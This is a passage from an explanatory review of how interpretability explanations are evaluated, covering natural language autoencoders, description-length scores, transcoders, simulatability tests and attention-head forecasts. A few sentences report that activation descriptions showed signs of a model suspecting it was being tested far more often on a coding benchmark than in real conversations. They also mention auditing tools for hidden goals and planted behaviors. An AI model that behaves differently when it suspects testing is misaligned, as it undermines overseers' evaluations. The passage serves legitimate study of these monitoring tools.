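Any detail that leaves this average unchanged earns no reward. Lek and colleagues propose a different task, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to choose "right".

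On the three open models, Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful to readers as those from ordinary training. Fewer of their claims were unsupported or contradicted (61% to 73%, compared with 78% to 84%), but most still lacked support. Lek and colleagues note that their new reward is still given for predicting the activation, so it may still favor unsupported wording.

### Identifying a state and characterizing it

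In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem would remain even if every claim about the text were true. In their terms, a description *identifies* an internal state if it picks it out from other states, and *characterizes* the state if it specifies what the state does in the model.

One example is a description which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the second part characterizes it. If someone deleted the second part, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the edit changed the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish between these versions because they imply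 different effects of changing the state.

This argument is strongest when the characterizing part adds nothing to the reconstruction, which won't always be the case. Two activations might follow the same apology, one in a model about to soften the news and one in a model about to refuse a request. If the vectors differ, a true statement about what each model is about to do would help tell them apart. Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can matter, since edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" and from "reward" to "penalty" changed the reconstructions enough to alter Claude's behavior. They reply that such words get credit for moving the vector to the right place, whether or not they describe its role correctly.

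Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. The error grew most when they deleted true claims, less for false but related claims, and least for unrelated false claims. The trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim.

The advantage of true claims seems at first to count against Šekrst and Geld. They answer that a measure of truth would score all false claims alike, whereas a measure of closeness would score related ones higher, as happened here. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because a related false claim usually contains something true. Naming the wrong Joseon king, for example, still conveys that the text is about Joseon kings. A reconstructor that responded only to the true parts of each claim would produce the same ranking.

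Šekrst and Geld make a stronger point when they note that every deleted claim was about the input text. The experiment included no claims about what the model was doing, so it can't show that the score favors true characterizations. The false-start experiment also suggests that they concede too much about the identifying part. Nearly all of its claims, which were also about the text, were false, yet the reconstructor could still use the descriptions to find the right activations.

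### Treating descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They advise readers to look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and to check factual claims against the text. They give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because these were more often true. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other methods.

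Text descriptions of activations helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language, often before the text gave any reason to think so. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

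Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use the tool, such as in detecting deception or hidden goals. One such use is finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic, descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs also became more or less frequent, as expected, when researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks could behave the same way. The checks support the claim that some state separates tests from real use, but they don't show whether that state is a belief about being tested.

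They propose that developers report identifying and characterizing claims separately, and mark each characterizing claim as a hypothesis until it passes a test that doesn't use the reconstruction score. The reconstructor can help set up such a test. A researcher rewrites the claim and checks whether the reconstructed vector changes. If the vector doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, she can add the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations and see whether the model's behavior changes in the way the claim implies.

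## Measuring the length of an explanation

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder can fill a description with false details at little cost, as long as it stays within the length limit. A stricter score would charge for every statement in an explanation and give credit only for the errors that the statement prevents. The *minimum description length* principle does this by measuring both in bits. For an explanation M of some data D, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write the total as

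L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and L(D | M) is the number needed to correct its mistakes. Their sum is the length of a *two-part code*. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the lowest sum.

### Four explanations of one component

Suppose a network contains an imperfect version of B, the carry component from the three-part adder. This version wrongly gives 0 for 1 + 9, 5 + 5 and 9 + 1. A researcher wants to send a friend B's value for all 100 pairs of digits.

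She counts 8 bits for each character of a rule. If the rule makes mistakes, she adds 7 bits for the number of mistakes and another 7 to identify each one, since 7 bits are enough to pick out one pair from 100. She could instead send the raw weights. If B is a single neuron with a weight for each possible value of each digit, plus a threshold, that means sending 21 numbers at 32 bits each.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
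|---|---|---|---|
| "0" (always off) | 8 | 301 | 309 |
| "a+b>9" | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| Table of all 100 values | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Raw weights | 672 | 0 | 672 |

The rule is a shorter explanation than the table even though it is wrong three times, and the difference grows with the size of the problem. For a component that checks whether two two-digit numbers add up to 100 or more, the table would need 10,000 bits and the rule "a+b>99" only 48.

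A wrong label raises the total if it leads the researcher to use a wrong rule. For example, the rule for "last digit of the sum" would be wrong about 88 of the 100 pairs. But if the researcher keeps the rule "a+b>9" and only misnames it, the relabelling argument applies and the total doesn't change.

### Why a short explanation might be easier to understand

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that understanding consists of compression. In one of his examples, a graduate student memorized a whole proof about a system of logic for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and can work out the rest. In Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate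 representation.

A reader who has memorized B's table is like the student, and a reader who knows the rule is like the logician. The account also fits the idea that someone who understands can answer new questions, because the rule covers sums the reader has never seen.

Penalizing length also penalizes the unrestricted alignment maps that can match almost any algorithm to a network. In a layer with 768 neurons, saying that neuron 212 holds the carry takes 10 bits. Saying that the carry lies along a particular direction takes 768 numbers, or about 6,000 bits at 8 bits each. A map that picks an activation separately for every mismatched pair of 10,000 inputs has almost 100 million entries. All three explanations could have 100% interchange intervention accuracy despite their very different lengths.

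A researcher could exploit a loophole in this measure by replacing the 100 million entries with one instruction, to use any activation that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts. This instruction is short and works for every algorithm, so a simple false algorithm with it might have a shorter description than a complicated true one. To close the loophole, researchers would have to forbid maps that use the network, or count the computation as well as the text.

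### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who receives the dictionary once and then, for each token, a list of the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the list takes at most about

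L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active features per token and a dictionary of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, that comes to 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry is active at a time, so this autoencoder is as sparse as possible by the usual measure, but identifying the active entry takes many bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993. Their own formula gives about 2,006, and they seem to have multiplied 7 by log₂ D instead of adding the two. Even with the lower figure, the ordinary autoencoder has the shortest code.

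These figures leave out the bits needed to correct the autoencoder's reconstruction, which recovers only 93% of the variance, and the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary takes about 154 million bits, which the savings over raw activations would offset after roughly 39,000 tokens. The savings from a dictionary of every possible text would never offset its size.

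Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had features that looked like small fragments. An autoencoder in between gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. A person would probably describe the digits in strokes too, although the only evidence is how the features look.

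Minimizing description length can also discourage needless features. Suppose 10% of texts are in French, 10% are recipes, and the two are independent. An autoencoder could have one feature for each property, or add a third for French recipes and use the other two only when the third doesn't apply. Adding the third feature always improves sparsity, here from an average of 0.20 active features per text to 0.19. But it slightly raises the average number of bits needed to specify which features are active, from 0.94 to 0.95. If 90% of the French texts were recipes, the third feature would be worth adding, because it would reduce the average from 0.94 bits to 0.60.

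A short explanation can be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require *independent additivity*, meaning that a reader must be able to understand each feature separately and combine the results. They count the features and their strengths as the explanation, but acknowledge that someone would still have to describe them in words, so the relabelling argument applies to this score too.

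### Splitting a network's weights into parts

A short description of activations doesn't show how the network computes them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore tried to find a short description of the weights. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists that add up to it. Their training method, *parameter decomposition*, has three goals:

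- The parts should add up to the original weights.
- On any given input, a few parts should be enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each part should be simple, which means that it reads from and writes to few directions in activation space.

A fact such as "the sky is blue" might be stored in weights scattered across several layers, but a single part could still contain all those weights. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose correct parts they knew, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. The method found the correct parts with small errors, but it needed too much compute for larger networks and was sensitive to its settings.

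A year later, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a successor method to split a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into parts that each read from one direction and write to one direction. The method allowed up to 38,912 parts. Training used about 10,000 of them, and each token needed 205 on average.

An explanation can use few parts per token without showing how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one could invent a separate part for every training text and tune it to give the network's output on that text. Each text would then need only one part, but the collection would be a lookup table. To prevent this, they require that the parts a text doesn't need can be removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. An invented part would fail this requirement because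 it would interfere with other texts whenever it was left in.

The safeguard seems to prevent needless parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The parts were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, judging by how often a language model could spot the one text in a group that didn't activate a given part or feature. This comparison left out cases where a part mattered only slightly.

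The decomposition is only partly faithful. With random removals, it predicted text about as well as the original model did when 27% of the way through its training compute. An adversary with 20 optimization steps changed the model's output moderately (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83), but one with 320 steps destroyed it (40.2).

The strictness of the removal test can also determine how short a circuit looks. In one example, where the model reads "< u , v" and predicts ">", a lenient search found a circuit of only 14 parts, which failed completely when an adversary chose how to remove the others. The circuit that could withstand an adversary was far larger, and even the similar prediction after "< u" needed 162 parts. Although its length was misleading, the 14-part circuit did show some of the main pathways, unlike the small pruned circuits for nonsense tasks.

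Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that interpretability needs short descriptions, but that it isn't clear what those descriptions should be of. They minimize the length of a description of the weights used on each input, but they want a short description of the computation. They don't know of a general way to measure how simple a part's computation is.

### Structural cost and alignment cost

Gauderis and colleagues separate the cost of describing a network's parts from the cost of relating those parts to what a reader knows:

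total length = structural cost + alignment cost.

The structural cost is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and the connections between them. The alignment cost is the number of bits needed to interpret each part in terms of the reader's concepts, so it differs between readers.

A small classifier uses 64 input features to identify one of two animals and one of two colors. Each weight adds 8 bits to its structural cost, and each part or connection adds 16. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and a total of 2,096 bits. Dividing it into a shared part, an animal part and a color part reduces the total to 1,824 bits. The color part doesn't need the shared part, and removing the connection between them reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

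Shortening the structure helps only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the alignment cost. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating animals from colors doesn't make the parts harder to interpret, but they don't calculate an alignment cost for this example. They say researchers have mostly reduced structural cost because it is easier to measure.

They also prove that, with a suitable code, a shorter structure always gives a shorter explanation overall. The code must assign fewer bits to structures that are easier to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This limits the result's usefulness, because the researcher must already know which structures are easier to interpret, and a test of understanding should find that out.

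Another of their requirements, which is more directly useful, is that the explanation of each part contain enough detail to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. Without this rule, the shortest explanation of every part might be "a mathematical function", which is true but uninformative.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Another way to score an explanation is to measure the length of a proof based on it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that output the largest number in a list. For each explanation, they wrote a program that uses the network's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They measured how much computation the proof needs and how close the bound is to the real accuracy.

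Running the network on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but there are 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Claiming that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a useful bound with less computation than checking every list. For example, if an attention head always favors larger numbers, the proof might check this for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers instead of for every list.

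Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations lead to tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply the test to any causal explanation, whichever method produced it. The test is also hard to cheat, because a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee or lengthen the proof but can't make a false guarantee true.

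The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A real network deviates slightly from any tidy explanation, and the deviations have no pattern that would shorten the proof. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0 and 20 small errors can each shift the lead by 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.45, which is too little to change the answer. A proof has to allow for the worst case of 2.0, so it can't guarantee the answer even though the explanation is nearly right.

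The experiments covered only one-layer networks without the neurons that most language models have between attention layers. Gross and colleagues could not shorten one important part of the proof much, and the proofs did not lead to new insights about the networks. The relabelling argument also applies here, because the proofs don't use the labels.

### The choice of language

The rule "a+b>9" is short because its language has a symbol for addition. In a language with only "and", "or" and comparisons between one digit and a constant, the researcher would need nine clauses, starting with "a is at least 1 and b is at least 9". Even at seven characters each, the clauses would take 504 bits, about five times as many as the table. The table would then be the better explanation, even though the component and its behavior haven't changed.

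Wilkenfeld says the choice of language doesn't matter much if the language is expressive enough and there is plenty of data. The usual reason is that translating between two languages takes a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible as the data grows. But labels for individual components describe much less data, so a few hundred bits can easily reverse their ranking by length.

The length of an explanation also depends on the reader's vocabulary. "Carry" takes 40 bits and is enough for anyone who learned addition at school, but anyone else would need a definition. A researcher could also invent a language where a single symbol means "whatever B computes". The explanation would take 8 bits and need no corrections, but the reader would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore have to choose the language before they see the network, and it should contain only terms the reader already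 understands.

Even in a sensible language, the shortest explanation may be hard to use. Wilkenfeld accepts that a computer could shorten a proof by exploiting patterns in its symbols without helping anyone understand it. He counts compression toward understanding only when people can use it to reconstruct the information they need. This seems right, so researchers who want to measure understanding have to check what readers can do with an explanation as well as count its bits.

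### Short descriptions of the wrong mechanism

Pressure for short descriptions can also make an explanation less faithful. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list. The network has two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same solution.

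Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature for that list. Describing the list with features that match the real neurons takes three active features, while the new feature describes it alone. But the network treats this list like any other, so the feature corresponds to nothing inside the network. Olah found that such features appeared only when the data contained repetition and the training rewarded sparsity.

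Counting the dictionary's length as part of the explanation might not prevent this. With enough repetition, the false feature would shorten the description of the data by more than its dictionary entry adds, because it captures a regularity that is in the data but not in the network. Olah had more success penalizing transcoders whose output responds differently from the network's to small changes in the input. This removed the false feature, though Olah presents the results as very preliminary.

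*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a larger distortion. Each feature in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads from one layer but can write to all later ones, so if several layers strengthen the same concept, a circuit diagram can show it once instead of at every layer.

The researchers built a network that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" in two steps. Four neurons in the first layer compute the XORs, and one in the second layer combines them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. The transcoder reproduced the network perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, with one for each of the four inputs that make the formula true and four for cases where an XOR is false. The transcoder's circuit therefore shows the answer coming straight from the inputs, although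 the network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. An ordinary transcoder, whose features write to a single layer, found both steps.

In their longer account, the researchers blame the sparsity penalty. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features incur four times the penalty. Transcoders can therefore reduce the penalty by doing most of the computation in early features.

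This explanation is plausible, but the toy network is weaker evidence for it than it seems. On average, 1.25 of the network's five neurons are active per input, compared with at least 1.75 of the lookup table's features, so a faithful transcoder would have been sparser by that count. The real penalty also depends on the size of each feature's output, so this count isn't conclusive, but training may have found the lookup table more easily.

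The obvious remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. The researchers had not tried this, but a commenter tried it on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. One possible reason is that the commenter's penalty leveled off for strongly active features, so writing to more layers may still have added almost nothing to the penalty.

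The evidence is better that the shift towards early layers happens in real models, whatever its cause. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software license with "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. The ordinary one showed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside features specific to the word and the license.

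Steering supports the second account. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and its prediction changed similarly for a license they had made up. The general features therefore seem to be real, and the cross-layer circuit had no counterpart to them. But nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the researchers acknowledge that the ordinary transcoder could have introduced some intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't use.

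### Two measures of simplicity that disagree

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests the common assumption among researchers that a network with fewer active features also has smaller circuits. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text. One received ordinary training, and the other was also trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the vectors that represent its input tokens. Both were over 99% accurate on the two-name task.

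The robust model looked simpler to a sparse autoencoder. It used 1,196 features on the task, compared with 1,612 in the standard model, and the autoencoder reconstructed its activations slightly more accurately. Elimadi then counted how many connections a circuit needed to recover a given share of the model's performance:

| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
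| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at 70% faithfulness, and the robust model has the smaller one at 90% and above. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit. If results below 85% are excluded, the two measures never rank the models in opposite orders, but at 85% the feature count still suggests a difference and the circuit count shows none. That tie may be an artifact, since the search tried only certain circuit sizes and could have missed a difference that fell between them.

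The advantage at 90% and 95% held for all four robust models that met Elimadi's criteria, and for another pair trained on a different collection of text. But the study covers only one small model and only one task that both versions performed equally well.

Measuring circuits in bits instead of connections changes the comparison again. The network has 32,491 connections, and specifying which 16,000 of them belong to a circuit takes about 32,500 bits. Specifying 2,000 takes about 10,800. At 95% faithfulness, the robust model's circuit is therefore eight times smaller when measured in connections but three times smaller when measured in bits.

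## Predicting behavior on new inputs and under new interventions

*Simulatability* tests whether anyone can use an explanation, which its length in bits can't show. Researchers give the explanation to a predictor, ask what the network will do in new cases, and count the correct forecasts. In *counterfactual simulatability*, the predictor sees how the network handled one input and must forecast its output on an altered version.

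1. An explainer accounts for the network's behavior on some input. The explainer can be a person, an interpretability tool, or a language model describing its own answer.
2. An examiner picks new cases without consulting the explainer, who might otherwise choose only the cases that the explanation covers well.
3. A predictor forecasts the network's output in each case, first without the explanation and then with it. The predictor can't run the network.
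4. The examiner runs the network and marks the forecasts.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it, the score is

gain = A₁ − A₀.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest improvement still possible:

normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% has a normalized gain of 0.5, as does one that raises it from 90% to 95%. The second figure is less reliable because, with 100 cases and a baseline of 90%, one lucky guess adds 0.1 to the gain.

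The relabelling argument doesn't apply here, since wrong labels lead the predictor to wrong forecasts, as the swapped labels did in the three-part adder.

Early studies, including one by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal in 2020, used people as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) cites that study for the distinction between counterfactual and *forward* simulation. In forward simulation, the predictor receives an explanation of the same case it has to predict, so the explanation can easily reveal the answer. Human studies are expensive, and most recent studies use language models as predictors. Most also test explanations of a model's answers, not of its components.

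### What makes a case new

A case is new if the explainer didn't use it to write the explanation and the predictor can't look up the result. Mayne and colleagues describe three ways to choose such cases badly. Changing one feature at a time doesn't show whether the explanation captures how features interact. Random edits can produce nonsense, such as a medically impossible patient. And if the new case is too different, the predictor needs facts that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor would also need to know what the model believes about dollar bills.

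Their solution is to use real records that differ in at most two features, such as two heart patients of different ages.

A new intervention can also be uninformative. Suppose the researcher labelled the adder's components after forcing A and B to 0 separately. Forcing both to 0 at once is a new intervention, but on 27 + 58 the predicted output is 70 under both the correct and the swapped labels. Forcing A to 3 and B to 0 is a better test, because the predicted output is 73 under the correct labels and 100 under the swapped ones.

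### What the predictor already knows

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) objects that people might predict a model's answers from their knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation. Language models can do the same. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, including one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

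Predictors given only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. They saw no examples of the classifier's behavior, but to reach 70% they must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations changed few predictions, and the average gains were small.

Very different explanations led to similar scores. One method associated the class "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that class. Both methods scored 71.2% on telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart.

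Poché and colleagues suspect that predictors mostly solve the task themselves, though they acknowledge that the explanations might contain little new information. Explanations helped more when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. Scores generally fell when they tried the obvious remedy of explicitly telling a predictor to simulate the classifier. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a similar instruction, telling the predictor to forecast how another AI would answer, even if the predictor disagrees. The predictors that Poché and colleagues tested were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may follow such instructions better.

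Without the baseline, a score of 71.2% would look like evidence that both explanations work. But a low gain over the baseline can mean either that the explanation is bad or that the predictor didn't use a good one.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Researchers can replace the class names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the predictor can't solve the task directly. It then has to work out what each class means from the examples and explanations. But this rewards any explanation that reveals the hidden names.

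Poché and colleagues demonstrated this leakage with an explanation that just names the predicted class. If the classifier assigns a biography to Class_0, the explanation is "surgeon". This explains nothing about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real method of the same type. Hiding the class name in the explanation too would not be enough, since "performs operations" reveals the class just as well. They recommend including such an uninformative explanation in every comparison to show how much of a score comes from leakage.

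Hong and Roth checked for leakage in another way. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini saw the passage and a model's answer to the first question, then forecast its answer to the second. The table shows the gain in exactly correct forecasts for three open models:

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
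| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or word part | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording evidently didn't help much. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but some of it could have helped anyone answer the second question. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5 mini changed its forecast from a date to "no answer", which was correct.

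To measure this effect, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to forecast another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of its own answers by 24.0 points and forecasts of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on whose reasoning it was. Some of this shared gain may be legitimate, because models can reach their answers in similar ways, but only the remaining 5.8 points are good evidence that the reasoning conveys something particular to Llama.

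### Explanations that models write about themselves

Mayne and colleagues found stronger signs of model-specific information. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer, and five other models predicted its answer to a similar question.

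The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This comparison is a useful control because the other model can convey general knowledge about heart disease but has no special access to how the first model decides.

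Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead in individual cases. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it avoids taking action when the numbers are equal. When the examiner swapped the men and women, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

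### Tools that read activations

These studies leave open whether looking inside a model makes its behavior easier to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviors found in real conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

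The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and discarded the rest. False claims were hard to spot because the investigator had thought each one plausible enough to test.

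Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance with the *AUROC*, the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed the AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results.

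The predictor used the tools' outputs, but the misleading outputs canceled out the useful ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the feature that the edit would change, but rarely connected them. For edits that affected the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

In the auditing games, by contrast, similar tools helped find behaviors that researchers had planted through training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to find because they show up as concepts unrelated to the conversation. A natural behavior usually depends on something in the prompt, which the predictor can read without the tools.

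They also applied a baseline to hypotheses that a tool had supposedly uncovered. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder had helped trace a model's unexpected Russian answers to badly translated training data. Given only a description of the behavior, Claude Opus 4.1 gave this cause as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. Both models predate the autoencoder paper, so they can't have memorized the answer. The tool's evidence may still have been useful, because the researchers had to find out which guess was right.

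Karvonen and colleagues did not let predictors change the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to forecast. This restriction makes the test fair but excludes tools that work by intervention. It also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, because some results may be impossible to forecast without running the model.

### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

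Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had more success with much smaller networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Half of the training strings were properly nested, such as "(())", and were labeled "true". The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were labeled "false". A network could therefore learn either to count parentheses or to check nesting.

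The counting and nesting rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but they differed widely from one another on 1,000 strings of this new kind. On these, 66 networks always gave the counting rule's answer, and 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18 answered mostly according to whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a rule that would have failed on the training data.

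Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its attention heads, using only ordinary strings. In a nested string, closing parentheses do not outnumber opening ones at any point. Some heads, called *violation-detecting heads*, attended to positions that violate this condition. Others, called *sign-matching heads*, attended to violations only if the last position was also a violation, and otherwise attended to the other positions.

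Either type of head suggests that a network tracks nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting answer on most of the new strings. Of all the networks in this group that did so, 68% had such a head.

Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with two alternatives. One used general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight, without reference to nesting. The other used only the network's depth, width and *weight decay*, a training setting that keeps weights small. The table gives the AUROC for picking out networks that follow the nesting rule, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

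| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The baseline predicts better than the heads when the forecaster has already seen networks with the same settings. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the baseline is little better than guessing, and only evidence from inside the networks is useful. The general statistics did at least as well as the heads, so a good forecast doesn't require knowing what any head represents.

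### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

To find out whether the heads implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less often, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The presence of sign-matching heads indicates that a network follows the nesting rule, but these heads apparently interfere with it.

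This result depends on how the researchers classified the heads. The suppression appears when they classify heads by behavior on the new strings. When they use behavior on ordinary strings, as in the forecasts, flattening attention tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two classifications differ because heads can change roles, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favored violations on the new ones. Heads classified as either type on the new strings also predict nesting, so their predictive and causal roles do differ, but less clearly than the main result suggests.

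The effects of ablations on ordinary inputs poorly predicted their effects on new ones. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of 0.6% but had large effects on the new strings. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on ordinary inputs but become unreliable on others. A circuit could therefore have an excellent faithfulness score on familiar data and still leave out components that matter on new inputs.

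Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Models with a head that attends to the main auxiliary were more likely to move the correct verb (AUROC 0.76).

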